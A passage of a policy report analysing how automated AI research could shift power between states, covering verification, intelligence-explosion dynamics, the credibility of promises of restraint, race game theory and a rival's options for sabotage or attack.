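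A rival that finds a data centre still has to work out what it is used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expresses doubt that satellite images can even distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Chips serving customers look the same from outside as chips running thousands of automated researchers.

Better algorithms leave even fewer traces. Researchers developed about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, according to an analysis cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so confirming the important ideas takes more chips. But a leading company already has those chips, and the tests would look like the rest of its work.

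Automation also removes evidence, because the closer a company gets to full automation, the fewer people know about it. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance AI research, and a foreign intelligence service can watch them, recruit them or hope that one blows the whistle. Automated researchers, which are easy to copy, are much harder to detect.

The most direct evidence is inside the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures, including how researchers spend their time and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. Outsiders would struggle to obtain either, but they could roughly estimate how many researchers a company employs and how it divides its computing power. If staff numbers fell while computing for internal AI use rose, that would suggest automation, though a company might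 cut staff for other reasons.

Outsiders can test a model only after its release. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, recalls in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that companies sometimes used to hold finished models back for many months. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although the United States had followed China's AI progress for years.

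That essay criticises mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. It warns that governments will mistake harmless projects for threats and overlook real ones. American officials might see China stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service and order an attack, or they might miss a new algorithm that matters far more than the chips. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly objects that the proposal's red lines are unclear and that states have no way to monitor them.

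We can put rough numbers on the difference between strong and weak evidence. Suppose a rival starts out 30% sure that the leading state is about to automate its AI research, and then discovers a huge new data centre. If the leading state would have built it with 90% probability when close to automation and 80% otherwise, the discovery raises q only to about 0.33. Now suppose the rival instead obtains an internal memo saying that AI does most of a company's research, and that such a memo is six times as likely to turn up if automation is close. That raises q to 0.72, well past the threshold of 0.5. The rival could therefore watch data centres for years without learning much, then decide to attack because of one leak, which might be out of date or fake. (An official announcement that the leading state had reached a treaty milestone would be even stronger evidence.)

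### Is a long wait or a fast race more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Brundage, argues that the long, ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more dangerous than its arrival. AGI here means AI that can reason, learn and plan across many fields. Until it exists, governments have to guess what their rivals can do and how they would react under pressure, and a longer wait gives them more chances to guess wrong. Kreps compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development might therefore be safer, provided governments can follow each other's progress. AGI might also help governments by simulating how a rival would interpret a move.

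Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, which looks long now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research. Kreps also assumed moderate transparency, meaning that governments could observe test results and the scale of training, but admits that a state that becomes transparent while its rival doesn't could be at a disadvantage.

Brundage thinks speed is the problem. Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and military contacts, while the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike at once, even on incomplete information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, though it counts as preventive war in this report. Counting chips would not remove the uncertainty, because it can be unclear who controls them, what they are doing and how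 good the algorithms are.

Both effects could be real, so the total risk depends on how much speed raises the risk in each year. If a slow race has a 2% chance of a mistaken attack each year, the total over 20 years is about 33%. A three-year race would be just as dangerous if its annual risk were about 13%. With these numbers, Kreps's conclusion holds if racing makes each year less than about six times as dangerous. Nobody knows whether the increase would be that small, but a fast race leaves less time to check a false alarm and less time for the leading state to compensate its rival.

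Kreps's argument is also in tension with Debs and Monteiro's. In their model, transparency prevents war because the rival sees the project early and threatens war until the leading state gives it up. Kreps wants the leading state to finish the project openly. But if the rival can see that the project is about to succeed, q rises to 1, and with Δ = 0.5 and d = 0.2 the rival attacks. Openness would help if it showed that the shift was smaller than the rival feared, or if it came early enough for the two states to bargain over the project itself.

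## How large and how fast a shift automated AI research could produce

Every threshold in the last two sections depends on Δ, the rise in the leading state's chance of winning a war. Nobody has measured Δ for automated AI research. Faster research raises that chance only if it produces much better models, companies and governments turn those models into weapons or economic growth, and armed forces put the results to use, all before the rival catches up. Good data exist only for the start of this process.

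### How much faster AI research has become

METR estimates Anthropic's rate of progress using the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

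METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes other developers' models, and it offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Lorica adds that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, but that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

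Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree. These gains do not show that AI can replace researchers, and Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 well below its human engineers at automated AI research.

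More automation also doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that automation may just be the next step needed to keep up the current pace. METR's result is evidence against this for now, because it measures how good the models are rather than how much work the AI does.

### Does the speed-up feed on itself?

A steady doubling of the pace is very different from an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when progress would keep accelerating even if computing power and human staff stopped growing. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models do more research, and that research improves the algorithms again. Progress accelerates by itself if

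return to research × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Making algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds around 6.5 ECI points. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. (Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.)

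They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9%. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain, which works out to 9% per point over the 16 points. The product above is then about 0.56. At that strength, the feedback amplifies progress but doesn't run away. A permanent 1% increase in research effort would eventually improve algorithms by about 2.3%, compared with 1% without the feedback.

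The fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the feedback may be weaker than this. But an average over 16 points can also hide a recent rise. If the gain was only 1.2 times after the first eight points, each of the last eight added about 15%, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

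*TasteVal* (2026) offers further evidence of a rise. It tests research taste, the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. The amount of computing power equivalent to a model's taste used to double with every 15.7-point gain in ECI, but since a recent break in the trend it has doubled with every 4.6 points. However, the test tasks run on a single chip and give quick, reliable scores, unlike large training experiments. The result also implies self-sustaining progress only if AI directs all of a laboratory's experiments.

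### What could slow the loop down

Experiments need chips, no matter how many automated researchers design them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the recent doubling rules out the strongest claims about this bottleneck, because the extra research labour did speed up progress. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Davidson therefore moved strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting an explosion afterwards.

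Some better algorithms also work only at a larger scale. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, automated researchers might discover a great deal in a month, but the developer might wait two years for a data centre large enough to use the discoveries.

Uneven automation causes a similar problem. Suppose training a model takes two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one almost free but can't improve the other. The cost of training falls by about half and then stops falling. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, with fast progress wherever AI can easily check its own work.

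Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, focuses on how long each trip around the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. If AI doubles the speed of computers in two years, and the faster machines halve the time needed for each further doubling, speed would mathematically become infinite after 2 + 1 + ½ + ... = 4 years. But if a trip can never take less than, say, a week, only finitely many trips fit into four years, and capability stays finite however much each one adds.

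Ord doubts that generation times can get near zero. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but improving the main training run takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fast loops will probably run out of improvements unless the slow ones keep up. Ord suggests that growth speeds up as automation shortens the loop, settles at a fast but constant rate, and eventually levels off.

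Even without an explosion, a rival would have reason to worry, because a tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year. Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, so a rival with complete access to a laboratory's data might still not know how large the coming shift will be.

Forecasts vary accordingly. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2026) expect that by 2027 a company would rather have only its automated researchers than a team of the best human researchers without AI. They call this level a superhuman AI researcher. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the project's estimate that, at full speed, progress from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually every cognitive task takes 1.5 years. If both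 forecasts are right, AI reaches that level by about mid-2029. Cotra notes that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year.

Forecasters in a pilot study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) were much more sceptical. They gave an 18% chance that six years of progress would happen in two, even if AI outperformed people on month-long research projects. That threefold speed-up is now the top of METR's range for Anthropic.

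### From better models to weapons and wealth

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in every field within a decade. A rival one year behind would then face technology ten years ahead of its own.

But models may not improve evenly. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely at first in narrow skills that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics, than in messier work. A state could gain a huge advantage in finding software vulnerabilities but very little in running a military campaign or managing supplies.

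*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that building AGI would not automatically make either superpower dominant. The system would have to do valuable things more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes it might not. The paper lists five ways AGI could change the balance of power. Economic growth, influence over information and new military capabilities could all help the state that has AGI. The other two, loss of control over the AI and domestic political upheaval, could leave the leading state weaker than before.

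In a 2025 chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon gives the example of an AI system with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Someone still has to build the factories and make thousands of production decisions, and then armed forces have to learn to use the drones. The people involved want different things and know things that they don't share, and greater intelligence doesn't remove those problems. Fearon suspects that the biggest military gains will go to whichever state reorganises its arms industry best, which might not be the state with the best AI.

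Karl Mueller, in the same collection, assumes that AGI would take more than a few years to spread through economies and armed forces. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, which now looks late, but the argument for a delay doesn't depend on the date. Robots that build factories might shorten the delay, but those robots would have to be built first.

Cyber weapons are the main exception, because a state can use them as soon as the model works. Fearon thinks that a state able to disable an enemy's command systems while protecting its own could greatly strengthen its conventional forces, at least for a while. If both sides have similar abilities, attacking may become less attractive, since neither can be confident its own systems will work. Fearon guesses that AI favours defence on the battlefield, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors and targeting make that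 more dangerous.

### Would AI end nuclear deterrence?

Better armies alone don't give a state a decisive strategic advantage over a nuclear power. In the chapter, Fearon mainly argues that AI won't remove a nuclear state's ability to retaliate, because that state can destroy cities without first defeating the other side's army. The United States still can't safely invade North Korea, even though North Korea's economy is tiny. Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear confrontation to an auction, in which strength helps much less and the side willing to accept more risk wins.

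To escape this, the leading state would need either a first strike that destroyed practically all of the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon gives several reasons to doubt that AI could provide the first strike:

- The attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody can test the whole operation in advance, so even a very capable AI couldn't reliably estimate its chances.
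- The rival can make choices at random. If a general picks a route by flipping a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will predict it.
- Decoys are cheap and make the search much harder.
- A cyberattack on command systems would probably disable them only temporarily, and the rival can disconnect the most important ones from outside networks.

A perfect missile shield looks even harder to build, and a desperate state could get around one by smuggling nuclear bombs into the other country or sending them into its harbours on undersea drones. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. If AI made it possible to track missile submarines in the oceans, they could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal instead.

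The best reply is that these countermeasures all address methods of attack that people have already imagined, and a century of new technology might include others. Fearon calls this kind of argument Calvinball, after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. If AI could do anything that physics allows, no defence would be worth planning. Racing for such powers would not make sense either, since nobody could trust even their own government with them. The only rational response would be to destroy all such research everywhere at once.

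That is a good reason not to base policy on unlimited capabilities, but it isn't evidence that a surprising capability won't appear. Fearon admits he has no answer if AI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons. He also accepts that AI could improve the odds that a first strike would succeed against a rival that left its forces unchanged. The case for deterrence is weakest if new methods of attack arrive faster than the rival can hide its launchers or build more submarines.

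Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, even if those beliefs are wrong. So even if Fearon is right about the technology, a state might attack to stop a disarming first strike that was never technically possible. Suppose the rival's leaders think there is a 90% chance that AI will raise p by only 0.05, and a 10% chance that it will defeat their deterrent and raise p from 0.4 to 1. The expected rise is 0.105, just short of the 0.11 needed in the earlier example to justify a limited attack with a one-in-ten chance of nuclear escalation. If they put the chance of losing their deterrent at 20%, the expected rise is 0.16 and they attack.

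### How long would a lead last?

Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI system and one a few months behind. Suppose a rival is six months behind the leading state, and each state's progress becomes ten times as fast once it automates its research. The rival automates six months later and stays six months behind, but six months of progress now equals five years at the old pace. When the leading state's progress levels off, the rival catches up within six months, unless the leading state has used its lead to prevent that.

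The rival would fall further behind if it had fewer chips. Suppose, for illustration, that it has 7% of the leading state's computing power. If experiments are the main bottleneck, that gap would slow the rival's automated research even with equally good algorithms.

Imitation helps the rival catch up. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. At that rate, a developer with 7% of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in roughly 8 to 12 months. The estimate may be too high because some of the models behind it used unusually large amounts of computing power for their capability. At the more common estimate of a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency each year, catching up would take nearly two and a half years.

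Theft could be faster still. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI in case China builds it first. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies build it first, copy their work through espionage, and then use it more effectively. A stolen model wouldn't come with the chips to run it, though. A state with 7% of its rival's computing power could run only about 7% as many automated researchers, so theft would do more to close a gap in the researchers' quality than in their number.

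A short lead can still be dangerous, because a leading state that expects its rival to catch up also expects to lose power. Mueller notes that a state with AGI might attack to keep its advantage. Suppose p has risen to 0.8 and will soon fall back to 0.4. A patient leading state gains 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 by fighting at the peak, which is more than the 0.2 that war destroys.

### The size and timing of Δ

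The size of Δ depends on what the two states would be fighting over. If Fearon is right, Δ is close to zero for a war to conquer a nuclear power. It could be much larger in a dispute over territory that neither side would risk its cities for, or in a contest fought mainly with cyber weapons. Those conflicts also destroy less, so a smaller Δ is enough to cause them. The rise from 0.4 to 0.8 in the running example is plausible for such a dispute, but for a war of survival it requires some way to avoid nuclear retaliation.

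The timing is also uncertain. The AI Futures Project forecasts most of the improvement in AI models within about a year and a half, and cyber capabilities would improve at the same time. Economic and conventional military power would probably take several years longer to grow. That delay matters in the running example with δ = 0.9, where a peaceful bargain exists if the rise takes four years but not if it takes one. With δ = 0.99, four years is still too short, and a rival that fears losing control of its nuclear forces to a cyberattack may expect to have less than a year.

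## Why the leading state's promise of restraint is hard to believe

Powell assumes that a strong state will never settle for less than it could get by fighting. Yet governments keep many promises that no court can enforce, because breaking them would bring retaliation, lost trade, a bad reputation or fewer deals later. If these penalties stayed large enough after a shift in power, the leading state could credibly promise to keep sharing, and its rival would have much less reason to attack.

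### What normally makes a state keep its word

Suppose the two states in the running example agree to split every year's payout equally. Before the shift in power, the leading state would gain only 0.02 a year by breaking the agreement, because it could demand at most 0.52. Afterwards it could demand up to 0.84, a gain of 0.34 a year. To deter it, the penalties for breaking the agreement would have to be 17 times as large as before, but the shift makes most of them smaller.

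The most direct penalty for breaking the promise is the rival's threat to go to war, which these figures already include. That threat weakens because the rival would now probably lose. Nuclear weapons limit how much it weakens. If Fearon is right that AI won't end nuclear deterrence, the rival could still resist coercion over its vital interests, and the winner of the race would not "rule the world", as a commentary from the research institute LawAI puts it. But few governments would believe a threat to destroy cities over tariffs or influence in a third country, so nuclear weapons do little to enforce promises about such issues.

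Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists economic penalties for breaking AI agreements, including tariffs, embargoes and an end to chip exports. These penalties work only if the countries imposing them have something the offender needs, and a state with much better AI might be able to make its own substitutes. Chips could remain an exception for some time, since Taiwan makes a large share of the most advanced ones. This exception matters more if China is the leading state, because Taiwan is unlikely to cut off the United States on China's behalf.

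Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that concern for its reputation would restrain a dominant United States. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a state for a broken promise the next time they deal with it, but a dominant state might no longer care how they treat it. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter somewhat, since Americans might rather be rich and admired than rule the world as tyrants, but they doubt this would be enough to make a promise credible.

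When each of two states would gain by cheating once, the threat of losing all future cooperation can still deter them if they are patient and don't know when their dealings will end. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), explains this standard result and why cooperation unravels if the states know which round is the last. Neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, because no punishment can follow. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. For a state that expects lasting dominance, the last round is the one just before it becomes dominant.

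### Power changes, and so do governments

Patell and Guest use "restraint" to mean an American decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even if AI gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage. They aren't sure such an advantage is possible, but they think fear of it could be enough to provoke an attack. They give two reasons a rival might not believe a promise of restraint.

The first reason is the power-shift problem. A government's behaviour today shows how it acts while other states can still constrain it, which may reveal little about what it would do without those constraints. A penalty that is large today may also become small relative to the state's economy. If AI made the American economy many times larger, a trillion-dollar fine would no longer be much of a deterrent.

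The type-shift problem is that a government's intentions can change. An election might bring in more aggressive leaders, or the same leaders might become more ambitious as dominance came within reach. In Patell and Guest's model, even a rival that trusts the current government holds back only if

chance that the government turns aggressive ≤ rival's cost of a preventive war / rival's loss if the leading state abuses its power

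If a war would do the rival a tenth as much harm as abuse by the leading state, the rival attacks once it puts the chance of that abuse above 10%. An annual chance of just 2.6% adds up to 10% over four years, or one presidential term.

A government that sincerely intends restraint can't prove it by spending money. Suppose the leading state would lose 5 in an attack, and that dominating the rival would be worth 20 to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would spend up to 5 to avoid the attack. An aggressive one would spend up to 25, because it would also keep its chance to dominate. It would therefore match whatever a restrained government was willing to spend, and the rival couldn't tell from the spending which kind of government it faced.

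A penalty that applies only if the leading state breaks its promise works better. In this example, a penalty above 20 would deter even an aggressive government, so the rival wouldn't need to know which kind of government it faced. But it is hard to find a penalty that large that a dominant state couldn't escape.

### When the rival has doubts

Patell and Guest conclude that a promise of restraint is very hard to make credible if the rival is sure that the United States will become dominant and want to abuse its position. The promise is easier to believe if the rival doubts that dominance is possible, that the United States is on track to achieve it, or that Americans would use it to threaten other countries' survival.

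These doubts multiply, so together they raise the chance of abuse that a rival will tolerate. In the example above, a rival certain of American dominance attacks once it puts the chance of abuse above 10%. If it sees a 50% chance that dominance is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would achieve it if so, it attacks only if it puts the chance of abuse above 40%. A promise that is only somewhat believable could then keep the peace. But these doubts would shrink as AI research came closer to automation, so a promise believable enough to prevent an attack today might fail to prevent one later, even if no one had broken it.

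The rival may also expect American dominance to be temporary. If it thinks it can catch up in two years, it only needs the promise to hold until then.

A promise of restraint might not prevent war even if the rival fully believed it. The restraint Patell and Guest describe rules out destroying or subjugating other countries but allows hard bargaining. The rival in the running example attacks because it expects worse terms, not because it expects to be destroyed. To prevent that war, the leading state would have to promise the rival a share of the benefits. That promise is harder to define than a promise not to invade, and easier to break gradually.

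Patell and Guest suggest several remedies and expect the United States to need a combination of them. It could train its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty, give Congress more control over first strikes, or keep many of its AI chips in another country that could seize them if the United States broke its word. More speculatively, it could build weapons that fire only in response to an attack, or set some of its data centres to shut down automatically if it struck first. Rivals would have trouble checking that the United States had no other AI systems or weapons without these limits, and a dominant United States might be able to take its chips back by force. Announcing such measures could also alarm rivals, who might infer that powerful new weapons were on the way.

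### Promising on behalf of private companies

The American government would also be promising restraint in work that private companies do. A president who promised a pause would need the legal power to impose it on those companies and a way to check that they complied.

Patell and Guest focus on the government because it would be the one to attack or coerce other countries. It can also buy AI systems from companies that remain independent. The Defense Department has already awarded contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

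Rivals may believe that AI companies and government are closer than they are. Patell and Guest cite research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. AI companies' own publications might strengthen that impression. In *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), for example, OpenAI staff analyse how AI could affect deterrence and national power, drawing on interviews with senior national security leaders.

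The government could make a promised pause more believable by showing that it controls the companies, perhaps by licensing their largest projects and putting inspectors in their data centres. But the same powers would make it easier to take over the companies' systems for military use. If it kept its distance, it would look less threatening but would have less power to make the companies pause.

Companies can also influence what governments believe about rival states. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying behind the idea of a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated foreign threats.

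### Would the leading state gain by going ahead?

A promise to stop short of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would need little enforcement if stopping were in the leading state's own interest. It might be, because developers could lose control of such a system, and the leading state would then suffer along with everyone else.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the usual assumptions behind arguments for a race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments are well informed and care most about survival. They argue that, under these assumptions, racing would risk war with rivals and loss of control. Even a successful project would give enormous power to the few people who ran it, which could end democracy at home. Both states would therefore rather hold back together than race,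 although each would race if it expected the other to.

They call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each state does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced.

To illustrate how much trust the states would need, suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone is worth 8, a race between both is worth 2, and holding back while the other races is worth 0. A state should then hold back if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. If the dangers of racing reduce the value of racing alone to 4, the threshold falls to 25%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even far from perfect inspections could work. They rely on inspections because they doubt that any realistic penalty could outweigh a threat to a state's survival.

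Katzke and Futerman argue that if an AI system would give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it is both more likely and more dangerous, though they take no position on how likely it is overall. To get so far ahead of every other army and AI system, the system would have to improve extremely fast, leaving little time to work out how to control it. A system that could defeat a superpower could also defeat the state that built it.

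They also describe a case in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the risk of losing control. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, building it looks safer. A modest risk of losing control therefore does not stop a state that strongly distrusts its rival.

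### From a prisoner's dilemma to a coordination game

Abraham and colleagues show when the risks are large enough to change the game between two countries. Each country chooses a normal or an accelerated programme, and exactly one develops AGI first. That country gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a chance x, less than 0.5, of coming first. If either accelerates, both suffer harm c, which covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between the great powers.

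If both choose the normal programme, each expects 0.5A + 0.5B. A country that accelerates alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Accelerating therefore pays, even against a cautious rival, if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

A country that accelerates alone gains the extra chance of coming first, x, multiplied by what coming first is worth, A − B. If this gain is larger than c, the loss both countries bear when either accelerates, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, in which neither wants to accelerate unless the other does. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the threshold between the two games is c = 2. Once one country accelerates, both bear c whatever the other does, so the other is better off accelerating too. A large c therefore makes mutual caution stable but does not rule out a race.

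Both countries see the same risk in this model, and neither can shift the harm onto the other. Abraham and colleagues don't estimate A, B, x or c, so the model can't be used to tell which game the United States and China are playing. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that including existential and systemic risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

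The model assumes that companies do what their governments choose, but a company's incentives could be quite different from its government's. Suppose c is 3 in the example above, so that a country would lose by accelerating alone. A company that received a quarter of the gain but counted only a tenth of the harm would gain 0.5 and lose 0.3, so it would still want to accelerate.

In a version of the model with many rounds, AGI might arrive in any round, and until then each country gets ordinary benefits from its AI programme. Suppose a country that accelerates alone would be 1 unit better off if AGI arrived this year. If the chance of that is 5%, caution is the better choice as long as the ordinary benefits from a year of mutual caution exceed those from a year of accelerating alone by about 0.05 units. If the chance is 50%, they have to exceed them by 1 unit. Caution therefore becomes harder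 to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may be hard from the start if faster progress also brings in more revenue.

### When would a state choose to pause?

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins, and that a state that pauses to make its system safe avoids the risk entirely. The 15% is their own judgement, based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

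The result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win safely. If the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, their formulas give these outcomes:

| Stable outcome | Cost of catastrophe, if both states are equally likely to win | Cost of catastrophe, if the leading state is 90% likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.0 |
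| Leading state pauses, rival races | never | 1.0 to 3.7 |
| Both pause or both race, depending on trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.7 |

A cost of 1 means that a catastrophe would be as bad as a safe win would be good. In the right-hand column, the rival has more reason to take risks than the leading state, which is the reverse of the usual worry. With a large lead, the leading state would probably win even after slowing down, so it has little reason to take risks. The rival will probably lose unless it cuts corners, so a catastrophe has to look much worse before it agrees to pause.

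Governments act on the risks they believe in, so they may not choose to pause even though human extinction would presumably be more than 3.7 times as bad as winning would be good. If they thought racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, a catastrophe would have to be about 2.9 times as bad as winning would be good, rather than 1.6 times, for a mutual pause between equals to hold. If they dismissed the risk altogether, they would race however bad a catastrophe might be.

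Roussel and colleagues think governments are taking the risk more seriously, and point to the AI safety summits and institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. They accept that there is still little room for a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues, however, wrote in October 2026 that the Trump administration had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would share human goals. They also quote a warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was falling behind.

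China's intentions are also unclear. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is racing to superintelligence. They also note that the United States has loosened some controls on chip exports to China, which a government determined to win a race might not do. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. In a trust dilemma, an American government that took this announcement as proof that China was racing would have reason to race too, even if Beijing had no such plan.

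In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause also only delays the shift in power. One of the states still develops superintelligence eventually, and a leading state with a 90% chance of winning the race keeps that chance if both pause. The rival can't attack in the model. If it could, it would compare its 10% chance of winning the race with what it could get by fighting now, and the leading state would still need to convince it that peace would be bearable if it lost the race.

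## What a rival can do before the shift: sabotage, attack, theft or racing

A rival that doesn't believe the leading state's promises has choices short of all-out war. It can try to catch up, steal the leading state's models, sabotage its research or destroy its data centres. Most of these only give the rival more time, so it has to weigh the time it would gain against the risk.

### Comparing the options

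Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), lists the attacks that China might make on American AI, from least to most severe: cyberattacks, covert sabotage of data centres, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks China is much less likely to use the most severe ones. The table below leaves out assassination and adds racing and theft. Its entries are rough judgements for a rival with far fewer chips than the leading state.

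| Option | Cost to the rival | Chance of success | Time gained | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | High | Low, unless progress at the frontier slows | None, but it may narrow the gap | Low at first |
| Theft of models | Low | High today | Up to the whole lead, if the rival has the chips | Low |
| Cyberattack or covert sabotage | Low | Uncertain | Probably weeks or months | Low to moderate |
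| Missile strikes | High | Uncertain | Months or years | High |
| Nuclear attack | Catastrophic | High | Years | Extreme |

Racing is the least provocative of these options, and if it worked, there would be no shift in power to fight over. But it makes it more likely that somebody loses control of an AI system. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, it also gives the other country a reason to accelerate.

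Theft looks better for a state that is behind. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal a current American model. If China had enough chips and could keep stealing well into an intelligence explosion, the United States might never get far ahead. A state that relies on copying also has a reason not to attack, since sabotage would delay the research it hopes to copy, as Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues.

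For an attack, the rival has to weigh the delay against the danger of a wider war. Being weak costs the rival in the running example 0.32 of each year's payout, so an attack is worthwhile if

chance of success × years of delay × 0.32 > direct cost + chance of escalation × cost of the wider war

Suppose a cyberattack has a 50% chance of delaying the leading state by six months. That is worth 0.08 of a year's payout to the rival. Missile strikes with an 80% chance of a two-year delay are worth about 0.5. If either attack escalated into a nuclear war that destroyed 90% of the stakes, the rival would get 0.06 a year instead of the 0.36 it could get at most from a peace on bad terms. At δ = 0.9, that loss adds up to three full years' payouts. Leaving direct costs aside, the cyberattack makes sense if its chance of escalating is below about 3%, and the missile strikes make sense if theirs is below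 about 17%.

So the more violent option can be the more attractive one. With a 10% chance of escalation, the missile strikes would be worth about 0.2, more than the cyberattack could be worth even with no risk. This depends heavily on the made-up 80% chance that the strikes succeed. If that chance were only 20%, the rival could accept no more than about a 4% chance of escalation.

### How likely is an attack?

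In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios for preventive war over AGI and judge the absolute probability of war to be low. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025) quotes in *Import AI 430* from a later version of the paper.

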